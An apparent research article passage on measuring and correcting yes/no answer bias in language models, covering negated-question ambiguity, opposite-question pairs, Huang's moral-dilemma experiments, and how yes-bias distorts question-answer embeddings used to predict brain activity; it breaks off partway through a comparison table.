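Some of these errors occur because the question is ambiguous, not because the models misread it. Across all models, accuracy was 29% on "Does it not follow that…?" and 49% to 58% on the other four kinds of negated question. In ordinary English, "Does it not follow?" invites agreement, so "yes" means that it does follow. The answer key uses the literal reading, in which "yes" means that it does not.

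A comparison of "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" supports this explanation. Because 11 of the 15 question templates involve valid inferences, the published accuracies and yes-rates allow an estimate of how often each model said "yes" to each kind of inference:

| Model | "Incorrect"/"invalid", valid inference | "Incorrect"/"invalid", invalid inference | With "not", valid inference | With "not", invalid inference |
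|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4% | 28% | 81% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 54% | 96% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4% | 27% | 92% | 30% |

All three models rarely called a valid inference "incorrect" or "invalid", so they had understood it. When asked whether the same inference was "not correct" or "not valid", they nearly always answered "yes", probably meaning that it was correct. A general preference for "yes" cannot explain this, because Opus and Gemma answered "yes" much less often when the inference was invalid.

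The low figures for invalid inferences point to another problem with the answer key. If Savir might be at the party, it does not follow that he will probably be there, so the key counts "yes" as correct for "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" But a conclusion that does not follow can still be true. A careful reader could answer "no" to both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?", just as a text can be neither formal nor informal. Asking "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" avoids this problem because the correct answer depends only on whether the conclusion follows.

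Gemma 4 31B's results fit this explanation. It correctly answered almost all the questions that asked whether a conclusion was valid or invalid, but only 85% of those that asked whether it was true or false. A model that differed from the answer key only in not calling unsupported conclusions false would score 87% on the true/false questions. A perfect reasoner that also applied this standard to "incorrect" and "not probable", and took "Does it not follow?" in its everyday sense, would get a floor of 0.60 and an answer bias of −0.30 on the test.

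The moderate negative scores of several strong models are therefore weak evidence of a preference for "no". On plain questions alone, the bias of Claude Opus 4.7 rises from −0.25 to +0.02, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from +0.10 to +0.35. GPT-5.4-mini still leans toward "no", but its bias shrinks from −0.34 to −0.22.

Models still differ widely without the negated questions, from −0.70 in Llama 3.2 3B to +0.97 in Qwen3 0.6B. Models used to grade other models' work differ in the same way. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tested 14 of them with positive and negated versions of the same prompts and found that some model families tended to agree while others tended to reject.

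## Whether opposite pairs cancel the bias: 1.35 million trials on ten models

Asking a question together with its opposite should cancel a lean toward "yes" or "no". Huang ran the most detailed test of this, but used moral dilemmas rather than concept questions. The effect sizes may not carry over, because dilemmas are meant to be hard to decide, while most texts plainly have or lack the property a researcher asks about.

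The test grew out of an earlier result by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025). In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, they compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of several models. In an experiment with 474 people, they reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings but the choice stayed the same. Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned toward "no", so their advice changed with the wording.

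In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help. A model biased toward "no" answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay. Cheung and colleagues repeated the comparison with 491 people, using everyday conflicts from Reddit. People's answers to the two wordings differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

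To look for the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the chatbot version had the bias, but the version trained only to predict text and one trained further on data from psychology experiments did not. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the bias probably comes from training models to be chatbots. Bhatt and Ivanova, however, found that instruction tuning reduced the bias on factual questions. The Llama comparison covers only one model family, and training a chatbot to be cautious might produce more "no" answers to moral questions without affecting answers to factual ones.

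These experiments show that the models lean toward "no", but they don't show why. When a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", the models could favor "no" because of the word itself, because it is the last option listed, or because it rejects what the question proposes.

### How a pair cancels a preference

Suppose that an unbiased model would say "yes" to question q with probability t, and that a bias adds w to the probability of "yes" for every question. The opposite question reverses the right answer, so

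y(q) = t + w

y(opposite of q) = (1 − t) + w

Putting these into the formulas for an opposite pair gives

content = y(q) − y(opposite of q) = 2t − 1

bias = y(q) + y(opposite of q) − 1 = 2w

The content does not depend on w. In the earlier picnic example, the content of +0.60 means t is 0.80, and the bias of +0.30 means w is 0.15. One pair cancels w whatever its causes, because a preference for a word, for the option printed first or for agreeing with the question adds the same amount to both answers as long as the format stays the same.

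The bias cancels exactly only if w is the same for both questions. If w were 0.15 for "outdoors" and 0.05 for "indoors", the content would be 0.95 − 0.25 = +0.70, and the estimate of t would be 0.85 instead of 0.80. Imperfect antonyms cause a similar error.

A strong bias can also leave nothing to recover, as when a model answers "no" to both questions about every text. Researchers who can see the scores are better off here. Let a be the evidence for q, and let k be a constant preference, both measured on the same scale as the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores:

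gap(q) = a + k

gap(opposite of q) = −a + k

Subtracting the second gap from the first gives 2a, however large k is. For example, if a = 1 and k = −3, the gaps are −2 and −4. Both written answers would be "no", but the difference of +2 shows that the evidence favours q. Written answers alone show which way the evidence points only when the evidence outweighs the preference.

### Separating the word from its position

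Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them with several reasoning settings, making 23 configurations. Huang took the 20 dilemmas from the materials of Cheung and colleagues and left the story unchanged in 19. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about vets, so the main results cover the other 18. In about 1.22 million of the 1,353,104 calls, the model had to choose between two fixed answers. In the rest, it had to give a rating or answer in its own words.

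The two questions in the basic pair differ in one word, with "Do you APPROVE" the action in one and "Do you OPPOSE" it in the other. The model has to answer "yes or no". Huang also asked both questions with the options printed as "no or yes", which makes four prompts, and repeated the set in 12 variants.

Reversing the printed order separates two preferences. A preference for the word "no" affects the bias in the same way in both orders. A preference for the last option favours "no" in the usual order and "yes" in the reversed one. Therefore

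word = ½ × (bias in the usual order + bias in the reversed order)

position = ½ × (bias in the usual order − bias in the reversed order)

A negative word score means a pull toward "no", and a negative position score means a pull toward the option printed last. The two scores add up to the bias measured when the options are printed in the usual order.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, the result was

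−0.91 = −0.70 (word) − 0.21 (position)

A bias of −0.91 means that the model said "yes" to fewer than 5% of the questions in the usual order, although half asked whether it approved of an act and half asked whether it opposed the same act. Printing "no" first cut the bias by nearly half, to −0.48, and the model then said "yes" to about 26% of the questions. A researcher who used only the usual order could easily have attributed the whole bias to a tendency to avoid the word "yes".

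Here too, the pair cancels the bias but leaves little content to measure. The average bias is −0.91, so the average size of the content is at most 0.09.

Sonnet 4.5 often failed to answer in the required form. Huang could score 81% of its replies in this test, and only 43% of cases had all four replies needed for the calculation. The 95% interval for the bias is −0.98 to −0.80, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the missing replies would have differed from the scored ones.

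### Separating the word from the verdict

The word score still combines a preference for the word "no" with a preference for rejecting whatever the question proposes. To separate them, Huang had the models reply with "A" or "B" and told them which letter meant "yes". Huang varied the verb, the letter that meant "yes", and which answer was printed first, making eight prompts for each dilemma.

Y is +1 when a reply affirms the question and −1 when it rejects it. The average of Y over the eight prompts is the verdict attachment, the preference for an affirmative verdict that remains when everything else is balanced. A preference for the letter "A" cancels because "A" affirms in four prompts and rejects in the other four, and a preference for the first option cancels for the same reason. The model's opinion of the act also cancels, because a model that approves of the act should affirm the "approve"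 questions and reject the "oppose" questions.

The other preferences can be calculated from the same eight replies by reversing the sign of Y in half of them. Reversing it for the "oppose" questions gives the model's opinion. Reversing it where "B" means "yes" gives the preference for "A", and reversing it where the "yes" option comes last gives the preference for the first option.

When it answered with letters, Sonnet 4.5 had a verdict attachment of only +0.04, so its many "no" answers seem to come from the word and its position rather than from a tendency to reject. It also had a preference of 0.40 for one letter over the other. Letters are therefore not neutral for every model, and a researcher who uses them has to swap their meanings. Both figures come from the 11 dilemmas for which Sonnet 4.5 gave enough usable replies.

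### GPT-5.6-Luna's hidden tendency to affirm

GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, gave almost the reverse result. With its reasoning switched off, its bias in the ordinary yes/no test was −0.08, and the 95% interval included zero. With letters as labels, its verdict attachment was +0.42. It affirmed 71% of the questions, whereas a consistent model would have affirmed half, so it often affirmed both that it approved of an act and that it opposed it. Its verdict attachment was similar when the labels were "1" and "2" (+0.38) or "+" and "−" (+0.39).

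The ordinary pair misses this because an affirmative verdict always comes with the word "yes". The word score is a sum:

word score = verdict attachment + preference for "yes" over "no"

Luna's word score was −0.03. Its verdict attachment could also have been +0.42 when it answered in words, if a preference for the word "no" contributed −0.45. A pair measures only the total, so two large tendencies that cancel give the same score as no tendency.

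Such a balance does little harm to a researcher who keeps to yes/no answers, because the remaining bias is small. It matters when a researcher switches to letters to avoid a preference for a word. For Luna, the switch would have replaced a bias of −0.08 with one between +0.19 and +0.56, depending on which letter meant "yes" and which answer came first.

Huang then repeated the whole test on three models, using a complete question about the other course of action as the reversed version, as in the experiments by Cheung and colleagues, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and its word score fell from −0.03 to −0.29. Subtracting the verdict attachment from the word score gives −0.45 for the approve/oppose version and −0.42 for the rewritten questions. The two results therefore fit a steady preference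 for the word "no" combined with a wording-dependent tendency to affirm.

The results with other labels fit this explanation less well. Luna had almost no preference between the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" (+0.02), and it preferred "I do" to "I do not" (+0.29). If it avoids "yes", it doesn't avoid affirmative words in general. Instructions such as "A for yes" may themselves make the model more likely to affirm.

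The Claude models changed differently when Huang rewrote the whole question. Their bias in the usual order grew from −0.74 to −0.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. So the bias measured with one kind of opposite doesn't reliably predict the bias with another, even for the same model and dilemmas.

GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 also had a verdict attachment, scoring +0.22 and +0.26 with letters and no reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini had a similar tendency with every pair of arbitrary labels, but Sonnet 5's disappeared when the labels were "+" and "−". An earlier version of Huang's paper had concluded that no leading model had a verdict attachment. The models in that version still show little or no attachment with letters, and Huang added all the exceptions later.

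### Why the bias appears in close cases

A fixed preference can change some answers but not others. To see which ones it changes, Huang also had the models rate, on numerical scales, how acceptable each act and its alternative were. The combined rating, θ, runs from −1 (firmly against the act) to +1 (firmly for it). Ratings were fairly stable across equivalent wordings, typically varying by 0.10 to 0.21.

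Huang then fitted a curve that predicts the yes/no answers from the ratings:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. As before, p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of endorsing the act, by answering "yes" to "approve" and "no" to "oppose" respectively. The shift m measures how strongly the answer format biases the model towards "yes", so a negative m favours "no". The width s measures how gradually the answers change as the rating moves from against the act to for it, so a small s means an abrupt switch.

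This invented example uses m = −0.10 and s = 0.15:

| Rating θ | "Yes" to "approve" | "Yes" to "oppose" | Bias | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.339 | 0.339 | −0.322 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.661 | 0.119 | −0.220 | +0.542 |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.018 | −0.047 | +0.917 |

The shift is the same in every row, but the bias shrinks from −0.322 to −0.047 because the curve is steep in the middle, where a small shift changes the probability a lot, and nearly flat at the ends. At a rating of 0.8, the bias would be smaller than 0.01.

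The average bias over a set of questions therefore depends on how many are close calls. A model may look unbiased on texts set in a park or a kitchen and still lean heavily toward one answer for a scene on a covered porch. This also limits the derivation above, which adds the same w to every answer. If the curve is right, w shrinks as the evidence becomes clearer, though it stays equal for the two questions in a pair.

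Close cases alone don't produce a bias. Huang counts 17 of the 18 dilemmas as close for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, yet the model's fitted shift for "approve" was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. Sonnet 4.5's shift for the same word was −0.70. Taken at face value, this means Sonnet 4.5 is more likely to answer "yes" than "no" to "approve" only when its rating of the act is above +0.70, and it rated none of the 18 acts higher than +0.67.

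Huang tested the curve on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, and recorded the predictions before scoring the yes/no answers. The curve predicted a word score of −0.44, and the actual score was −0.49. For position, it predicted −0.37, and the result was −0.32. It predicted individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate than the curve. The curve explains why the bias is concentrated in close cases, but it isn't accurate enough to correct single answers.

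### What more reasoning changed

The table compares each model without reasoning and at the highest reasoning setting tested. The bias figures come from the ordinary pair with "yes" printed first, and the verdict attachment figures come from the test with letters.

| Model | Bias, no reasoning | Bias, highest setting | Verdict attachment, no reasoning | Verdict attachment, highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
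| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.22 | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.42 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.04 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.11 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.42 | +0.23 |

Reasoning reduced the bias in all four Claude models and almost eliminated it in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, the pull toward the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but the pull toward the word "no" stayed at about −0.15. GPT-5.4 mini had no measurable bias without reasoning but leaned toward "yes" with it, by +0.19 at the low reasoning setting and +0.11 at the high one. Luna kept about half of its verdict attachment at the high setting.

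The comparison is imperfect for some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave many more usable replies with reasoning than without, so its two figures cover different sets of answers. Huang tested Sonnet 4.6 at the highest setting about two weeks after the other settings, and its behaviour may have changed in between.

Requesting reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will do any. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of its calls, and Luna used none in 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, the model typically used seven. Researchers who rely on reasoning to reduce a bias should check how many reasoning tokens the model used.

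### Letting the model answer in its own words

Having the model answer in its own words also avoids a preference for an answer word. Huang asked the models what they would do in each dilemma and told them to name one course of action without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then separately recorded which of the two courses, if either, each reply named.

The 21 configurations in this test gave 23,035 replies. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of them, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge found a clear choice and the other didn't. Swapping the two courses in the judges' prompts reversed none of 2,257 decisions, so the judges did not seem to reintroduce the bias that the free answers were meant to avoid.

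Huang also read 120 replies, deliberately including many unclear ones, without seeing the judges' decisions. When Huang and a judge both found a choice in a reply, they almost always agreed on what it was. They agreed less often on whether the reply made a choice at all (88% of the time with the Claude judge and 78% with the GPT judge), so the method is weakest on replies that avoid a decision.

Across the dilemmas, a model's free answers had a median correlation of 0.87 with its ratings, and also 0.87 with its balanced approve/oppose answers. For a typical model, then, combining opposite questions ordered the dilemmas much as the free answers did, even though the single yes/no answers were biased.

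For a concept question, a researcher could ask "Where does the scene take place?" and have a second model sort the replies into "outdoors", "indoors" and "neither". The "neither" category would also cover texts for which neither description is right. This method works less well for a question such as "Does the input mention time?", because a free description of a text may leave out a passing reference to Tuesday, and the second model would then wrongly record that the text doesn't mention time. If the second model answered the original yes/no question about the description, its own bias would enter the data.

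### The cost in model calls

Suppose a researcher wants the answers to 50 questions about each of 1,000 texts, with one call per question and text. The remedies multiply the number of calls as follows:

| Method | Calls per question and text | Total calls | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 1 | 50,000 | Leaves any bias in place |
| Single question with more reasoning | 1, but longer | 50,000 | Can leave a bias or add one |
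| Opposite pair | 2 | 100,000 | Needs an exact opposite |
| Opposite pair in both printed orders | 4 | 200,000 | Cannot separate the word from the verdict |
| Letters, all eight prompts | 8 | 400,000 | Depends on how the opposite is worded |
| Free answer and one judge | 2 | 100,000 | The answer may not address the question |
| Free answer and two judges | 3 | 150,000 | The same |

Calibration needs fewer calls, only one per question and text plus a sample for measuring the preference, but it requires access to the scores or a way to do without them.

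The larger designs are mainly useful for identifying what a bias consists of. Someone who only wants to cancel it can use the ordinary pair, which removes a preference for a word, a position or a verdict from the content in the same way. Running all eight prompts on 100 texts for one question takes 800 calls and would show whether switching to letters is likely to help.

Asking the same question again is a poor use of extra calls. In the earlier version of Huang's paper, repeated calls with an identical prompt gave unanimous answers 82% to 92% of the time for most configurations. But for 15% to 50% of the dilemmas, at least two equivalent wordings produced opposite majority answers.

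Researchers should also collect both halves of a pair at the same time. Between June and August 2026, the effect of the printed order on Sonnet 4.6 shrank from −0.18 to −0.09 in matched tests, although the model's name had not changed and its maker describes the model behind that name as fixed. If a researcher asks a question in June and its opposite in August, a change like this won't cancel, and part of it will look like a difference between the texts.

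## How yes-bias distorts an embedding made of yes/no answers

A question-answer embedding combines hundreds of answers about each text, so a bias toward "yes" can distort both single columns and comparisons between whole texts. The harm depends on how researchers use the embedding. Benara and colleagues, who introduced the QA-Emb method, used it mainly to predict brain activity.

### How QA-Emb works

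Three people each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Benara and colleagues wanted to use the words of the stories to predict activity in about 100,000 small regions, called voxels, of each person's brain.

GPT-4 wrote the 674 questions in response to six prompts. Some prompts were requests for questions about the meaning of any text, and others for questions suited to first-person stories. One was a request for properties that neuroscience and psychology suggest might matter to the brain, and another included sentences from the stories.

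Two small models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered the questions for each point in a story from only the ten words leading up to it. The researchers used two prompts, one that asked for "yes" or "no" followed by an explanation and one that showed a few worked examples first. They averaged the answers, so an entry in the embedding was a fraction when the answers differed.

Finally, they fitted a ridge regression, which predicts the brain's response as a weighted sum of the answers and penalises large weights. On two stories left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.116. This was 26% higher than with Eng1000, an older embedding of 985 numbers based on which words occur together, and 5% higher than with BERT, a language model from 2018. It was 7% lower than with the best embedding taken from the internal numbers of LLaMA models.

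A much shorter list of questions worked almost as well. For one of the three participants, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 numbers of Eng1000. The 29 include "Does the sentence include dialogue?" and "Is time mentioned in the input?"

These results come from small models released in 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) reduced 606 questions to 35 and used them to predict fMRI responses 12% better than LLaMA-based embeddings did. A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) found the work solid but doubted this comparison. The LLaMA models had seen only ten words of context, which the reviewer considered a handicap, and they still did clearly better for one of the three original participants.

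Singh and colleagues list the accuracy of the yes/no answers as a limitation, because if a model answers a question wrongly, the weight for that question doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

### The question about math research

Benara and colleagues checked how accurately the models answered yes/no questions about texts from 54 collections. Each collection had known answers to one question, such as whether a text involved crime, supported abortion or contained a bad movie review. The models were fairly accurate on average but did poorly on some collections.

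The models did worst on the question "Is the input about math research?" The texts that should have received a "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and usually contained numbers, mathematical notation and statistics. The models answered "yes" to most of these too, so their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the models applied a loose criterion, but not that they were biased toward the word "yes". They may have treated "about math research" as "research that uses math". In that case they would answer "yes" for a chemistry paper and "no" for a recipe. Reversing the question would show whether the cause was this loose interpretation or a bias toward "yes".

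The same 54 collections could help separate these explanations, because some of their questions are near-opposites, such as whether a text is grammatical and whether it is ungrammatical. Benara and colleagues compared the models by accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model answered "yes" to both.

The test was also harder than the brain experiment because its texts were longer. They averaged more than 50 words, and some ran to over 1,000, while the brain experiment used ten-word story excerpts. A longer text offers more details that could justify a loose "yes".

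No published study appears to have measured yes-bias in each column of a question-answer embedding against true labels. The calculations below therefore use invented error rates to show how much a given bias would distort the embedding. They do not estimate how large the bias is in QA-Emb.

### The damage to one column

Let π be the base rate of a property, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The yes-rate of the column is

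r = πH + (1 − π)F

A useful summary of the column's quality is its correlation with the true answers, also written as 1s and 0s. Both the answer and the truth are 1 for a share πH of the texts. Subtracting the share expected if they were unrelated, πr, gives their covariance:

πH − πr = π(1 − π)(H − F)

The standard deviations are √(π(1 − π)) for the truth and √(r(1 − r)) for the answers. Dividing the covariance by both gives

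correlation = (H − F) × √(π(1 − π) / (r(1 − r)))

*Mind your prevalence!* gives an equivalent formula for classifiers in general.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts mention time, so π is 0.1. The table compares a column with few errors, one with a strong lean toward "yes" and one with a strong lean toward "no":

| Column | H | F | "Yes" to the 100 texts with the property | "Yes" to the 900 without it | Share of "yes" answers that are true | Correlation with the truth |
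|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95 | 45 | 68% | 0.78 |
| Lean toward "yes" | 0.99 | 0.40 | 99 | 360 | 22% | 0.36 |
| Lean toward "no" | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 9 | 85% | 0.62 |

Because of its lean toward "yes", the model answers "yes" for four more texts that mention time and 315 more that don't. Only about one in five of the texts with a 1 in this column mentions time.

The bias causes nearly all of the drop in correlation between the first two columns. The rest comes from lower sensitivity, since d′ falls from 3.29 to 2.58. If d′ stayed at 3.29 while the false-alarm rate rose to 0.40, the hit rate would be 0.999 and the correlation would still be only 0.36.

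The column that leans toward "no" misses half of the texts that mention time, yet it correlates much more strongly with the truth than the column that leans toward "yes". Sensitivity cannot explain this advantage, because the "no"-leaning column's sensitivity is slightly lower. When a property is rare, many more texts can produce a false alarm than a miss.

The harm therefore depends heavily on the base rate. The next table keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates and changes only how common the property is:

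| Base rate | Correlation, few errors | Correlation, lean toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

A yes-biased question would perform far better in a test on a balanced set than on a collection where few texts have the property it asks about.

The closest real example comes from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*. They trained a small model to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions in the style of QA-Emb. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" 17% of the time on the test texts. The small model's published hit rate and precision imply that it answered "yes" about 22% of the time. The two models agreed on 93% of all answers, but when the small model answered "yes", GPT-4o-mini had answered "no" 28% of the time.

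The training method probably caused this lean. Because "yes" answers were scarce, Sun and colleagues used a weight of 4.96 in training. They describe it as the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers, but its size matches the ratio of "no" to "yes", so each "yes" example probably counted as much as 4.96 "no" examples. Suppose GPT-4o-mini says "yes" with probability p to a certain kind of text. A model trained with weight w on the "yes" answers learns to output

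w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

This is above 0.5 whenever p is above 1 / (1 + w), which is about 0.17 here. The small model would therefore answer "yes" to texts for which GPT-4o-mini would usually answer "no". The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini had a bias of its own, because its answers were treated as correct.

### The damage to similarity

Researchers often compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity. For rows of 1s and 0s, this is

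cosine = shared "yes" answers / √("yes" answers for text 1 × "yes" answers for text 2)

Now suppose that an embedding has m questions, that every column has the same yes-rate r, and that the columns are independent. Each text then gets about mr "yes" answers. Two unrelated texts share about mr² of them by chance, so their expected cosine is close to

mr² / mr = r

With few errors, the yes-rate in the example is 0.14, and unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.14. When the model leans toward "yes", both rise to 0.46. The cosine rises because the texts share many more false alarms, not because they are more alike.

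This higher baseline would do little harm if related texts rose by the same amount. They don't. Consider two texts with exactly the same true properties, and assume that the model's errors on one are independent of its errors on the other. For each question, they share a "yes" with probability H² if they have the property and F² if they lack it, so their expected cosine is

(πH² + (1 − π)F²) / r

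Subtracting the baseline r leaves

difference = π(1 − π)(H − F)² / r

| Columns | Cosine of unrelated texts | Cosine of texts with the same properties | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Few errors | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Lean toward "yes" | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Lean toward "no" | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

With the lean toward "yes", two texts about exactly the same things are hardly more similar than two texts with nothing in common.

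Asking many questions helps because random differences average out. With 674 independent columns, the cosine of unrelated texts has a standard deviation of about 0.025, so a difference of 0.07 is still nearly three times the random variation. With 29 columns, the standard deviation is about 0.12, and a difference of 0.07 is too small to see in a single pair. Real questions overlap, so 674 of them carry less information than 674 independent ones. For example, the 29 questions in the brain study include both "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and the same question with "reference" instead of "mention".

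A higher baseline also matters less when only the order of the similarities counts. Sun and colleagues compared the model's similarities with human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which doesn't change when a constant is added to all the cosines. But a fixed rule such as "treat texts with a cosine above 0.4 as related" would wrongly count the average unrelated pair as related.

### Uses that tolerate a constant column

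The extreme case of yes-bias is a question that gets "yes" for every text. Its column contains no information, but the damage depends on the method:

| Method | Effect of a column of 1s | Effect of a column of 0s |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with an intercept | None: the intercept absorbs it | None |
| Euclidean distance | None: the two texts never differ in it | None |
| Cosine similarity | Makes nearly all texts look more alike | None |

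In regression, the intercept, a constant added to every prediction, can offset whatever a column with the same answer for every text adds. Such a column also has no effect on the Euclidean distance between two rows of 1s and 0s, which is the square root of the number of columns in which they differ. Cosine similarity, however, counts every shared "yes" toward likeness, including one that all texts share.

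A few columns that are "yes" for every text can raise the baseline cosine considerably. When yes-rates differ between columns, the baseline is roughly the sum of the squared yes-rates divided by the sum of the yes-rates. If 90 questions have a yes-rate of 0.14 and ten more get "yes" for every text, the baseline rises from 0.14 to about (90 × 0.14² + 10) / (90 × 0.14 + 10), or 0.52. Sun and colleagues report that many questions written in the style of QA-Emb consistently get "yes". Those answers may be correct, since a property can be present in nearly every text, but they affect the cosine in the same way as errors.

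Benara and colleagues used all three methods. Besides the regression on brain activity, they grouped movie reviews, news and other texts by Euclidean distance and matched search queries with documents by cosine similarity. For the search task they learned a multiplier for each of 2,000 questions. A multiplier can shrink a useless column to zero, but it cannot subtract the baseline from a column that is "yes" for half the texts. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right document always comes first, was 0.45 for QA-Emb and 0.77 for BM-25, a standard formula based on matching words. Combining the two raised it to 0.80. The experiment doesn't show how much of QA-Emb's weakness came from biased answers, since 2,000 general questions may miss the details that identify a document.

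A column that is biased but not constant also harms regression and Euclidean distance. If a column's yes-rate is r, two unrelated texts differ in that column with probability 2r(1 − r). Raising the yes-rate from 0.14 to 0.46 raises this probability from 0.24 to 0.50, so the bias roughly doubles the column's contribution to the squared distance, even though the column carries less information.

In regression, suppose a voxel's response rises by an amount β when the text mentions time, and that the model's errors have nothing to do with the response. With this question alone, the fitted weight would be

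weight = β × (share of "yes" answers that are true − share of "no" answers that are false)

In the example, the weight falls from 0.67β to 0.21β. The column also explains less of the response's variation, falling from 61% to 13% of what error-free answers would explain. This percentage is the square of the column's correlation with the truth. A map of the weights would make the voxel appear to hardly respond to mentions of time, when the low weight is due to errors in the column.

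Predictions from many questions are more robust than these figures suggest, because one column can compensate for errors in another. If a column about math research contains false alarms from chemistry papers, a regression can use a column about chemistry to offset them. Two results from Benara and colleagues are consistent with this. When they used one model and prompt instead of averaging several, the correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.116 to between 0.105 and 0.114. They also trained a small model to imitate LLaMA-3 8B's answers. Its answers on new stories differed from LLaMA's 11.5% of the time, but the average correlation was 0.111, close to the original method's 0.114. *CHiLL* (McInerney and van de Meent, 2023) used a language model to answer experts' questions about health records, then used the answers in simple linear models, which performed about as well as linear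 models built on reference features.

Good predictions do not guarantee meaningful weights, though. The reviewer in *Open reviews* points out that a different but mathematically equivalent set of features would predict brain activity equally well with different weights.

Singh and colleagues therefore tested the weights separately. They wrote stories in which each paragraph emphasised the subject of one question, such as locations, and recorded one participant's brain responses. For 33 of the 35 questions, the response pattern correlated positively with the map of weights, though the average correlation was only 0.16. This suggests that most of the columns measured something related to their questions. It does not rule out a yes-bias, because a column with many false yes answers can still produce a map that correlates weakly but positively with the brain's response.

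### When the bias differs between texts

So far we have assumed that the false-alarm rate is the same for all texts without the property. If it rises with text length, for example, the bias also adds false patterns to the embedding.

A long text offers more material that could loosely justify a "yes" than a short one. In a hypothetical collection, half the texts are long and half are short, and every column has a yes-rate of 0.46 for long texts and 0.14 for short ones, with the same error rates as before. Two columns about unrelated properties would now have a correlation of about 0.12, because both contain more 1s for long texts. In an embedding with hundreds of such columns, principal component analysis, which finds patterns shared by many columns, would find one that accounts for 12% of all the variation. This pattern would only separate long texts from short ones, though a researcher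 might mistake it for an important theme.

The similarities are misleading as well. The table gives the expected cosine for pairs of unrelated texts, before and after subtracting each column's average:

| Pair of unrelated texts | Raw cosine | After subtracting column averages |
|---|---|---|
| Two long texts | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| One long, one short | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Two short texts | 0.14 | 0.17 |

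In the raw numbers, long texts look as if they share a subject. Subtracting the averages only weakens this effect, and it makes the short texts look even more alike than the long ones.

Every excerpt in the brain study had ten words, so length could not have caused this, but topic could have. In the check on math research, the false "yes" answers came from quantitative fields. The same collection of datasets also has questions about physics, statistics and computer science. If a model read all four questions loosely, papers from all four fields would get the same four 1s, and the embedding would no longer distinguish between the fields. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* found that models lean toward "no" when they don't know a fact. This could also make texts about obscure subjects look alike, because they would share too many "no" answers.

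Correlated errors like these harm a regression more than random ones. If a model answers "yes" too often when asked whether passages of dialogue mention time, and dialogue itself activates part of the brain, the "time" column will help predict that activity even if mentions of time have no effect on it. The predictions may improve, but it would be wrong to explain the activity by mentions of time.

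### Four ways of treating the answers

A researcher with biased columns can leave the answers as they are, subtract each column's average, choose a new threshold for each question, or subtract the answer to the opposite question. We can compare these options using the column with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. We assume that every column in the embedding is like it, and that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal spread for texts with and without the property, so that the bias is a threshold set too low.

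| Treatment | Correlation with the truth | Cosine, unrelated texts | Cosine, same properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Column average subtracted | 0.36 | 0 | 0.13 |
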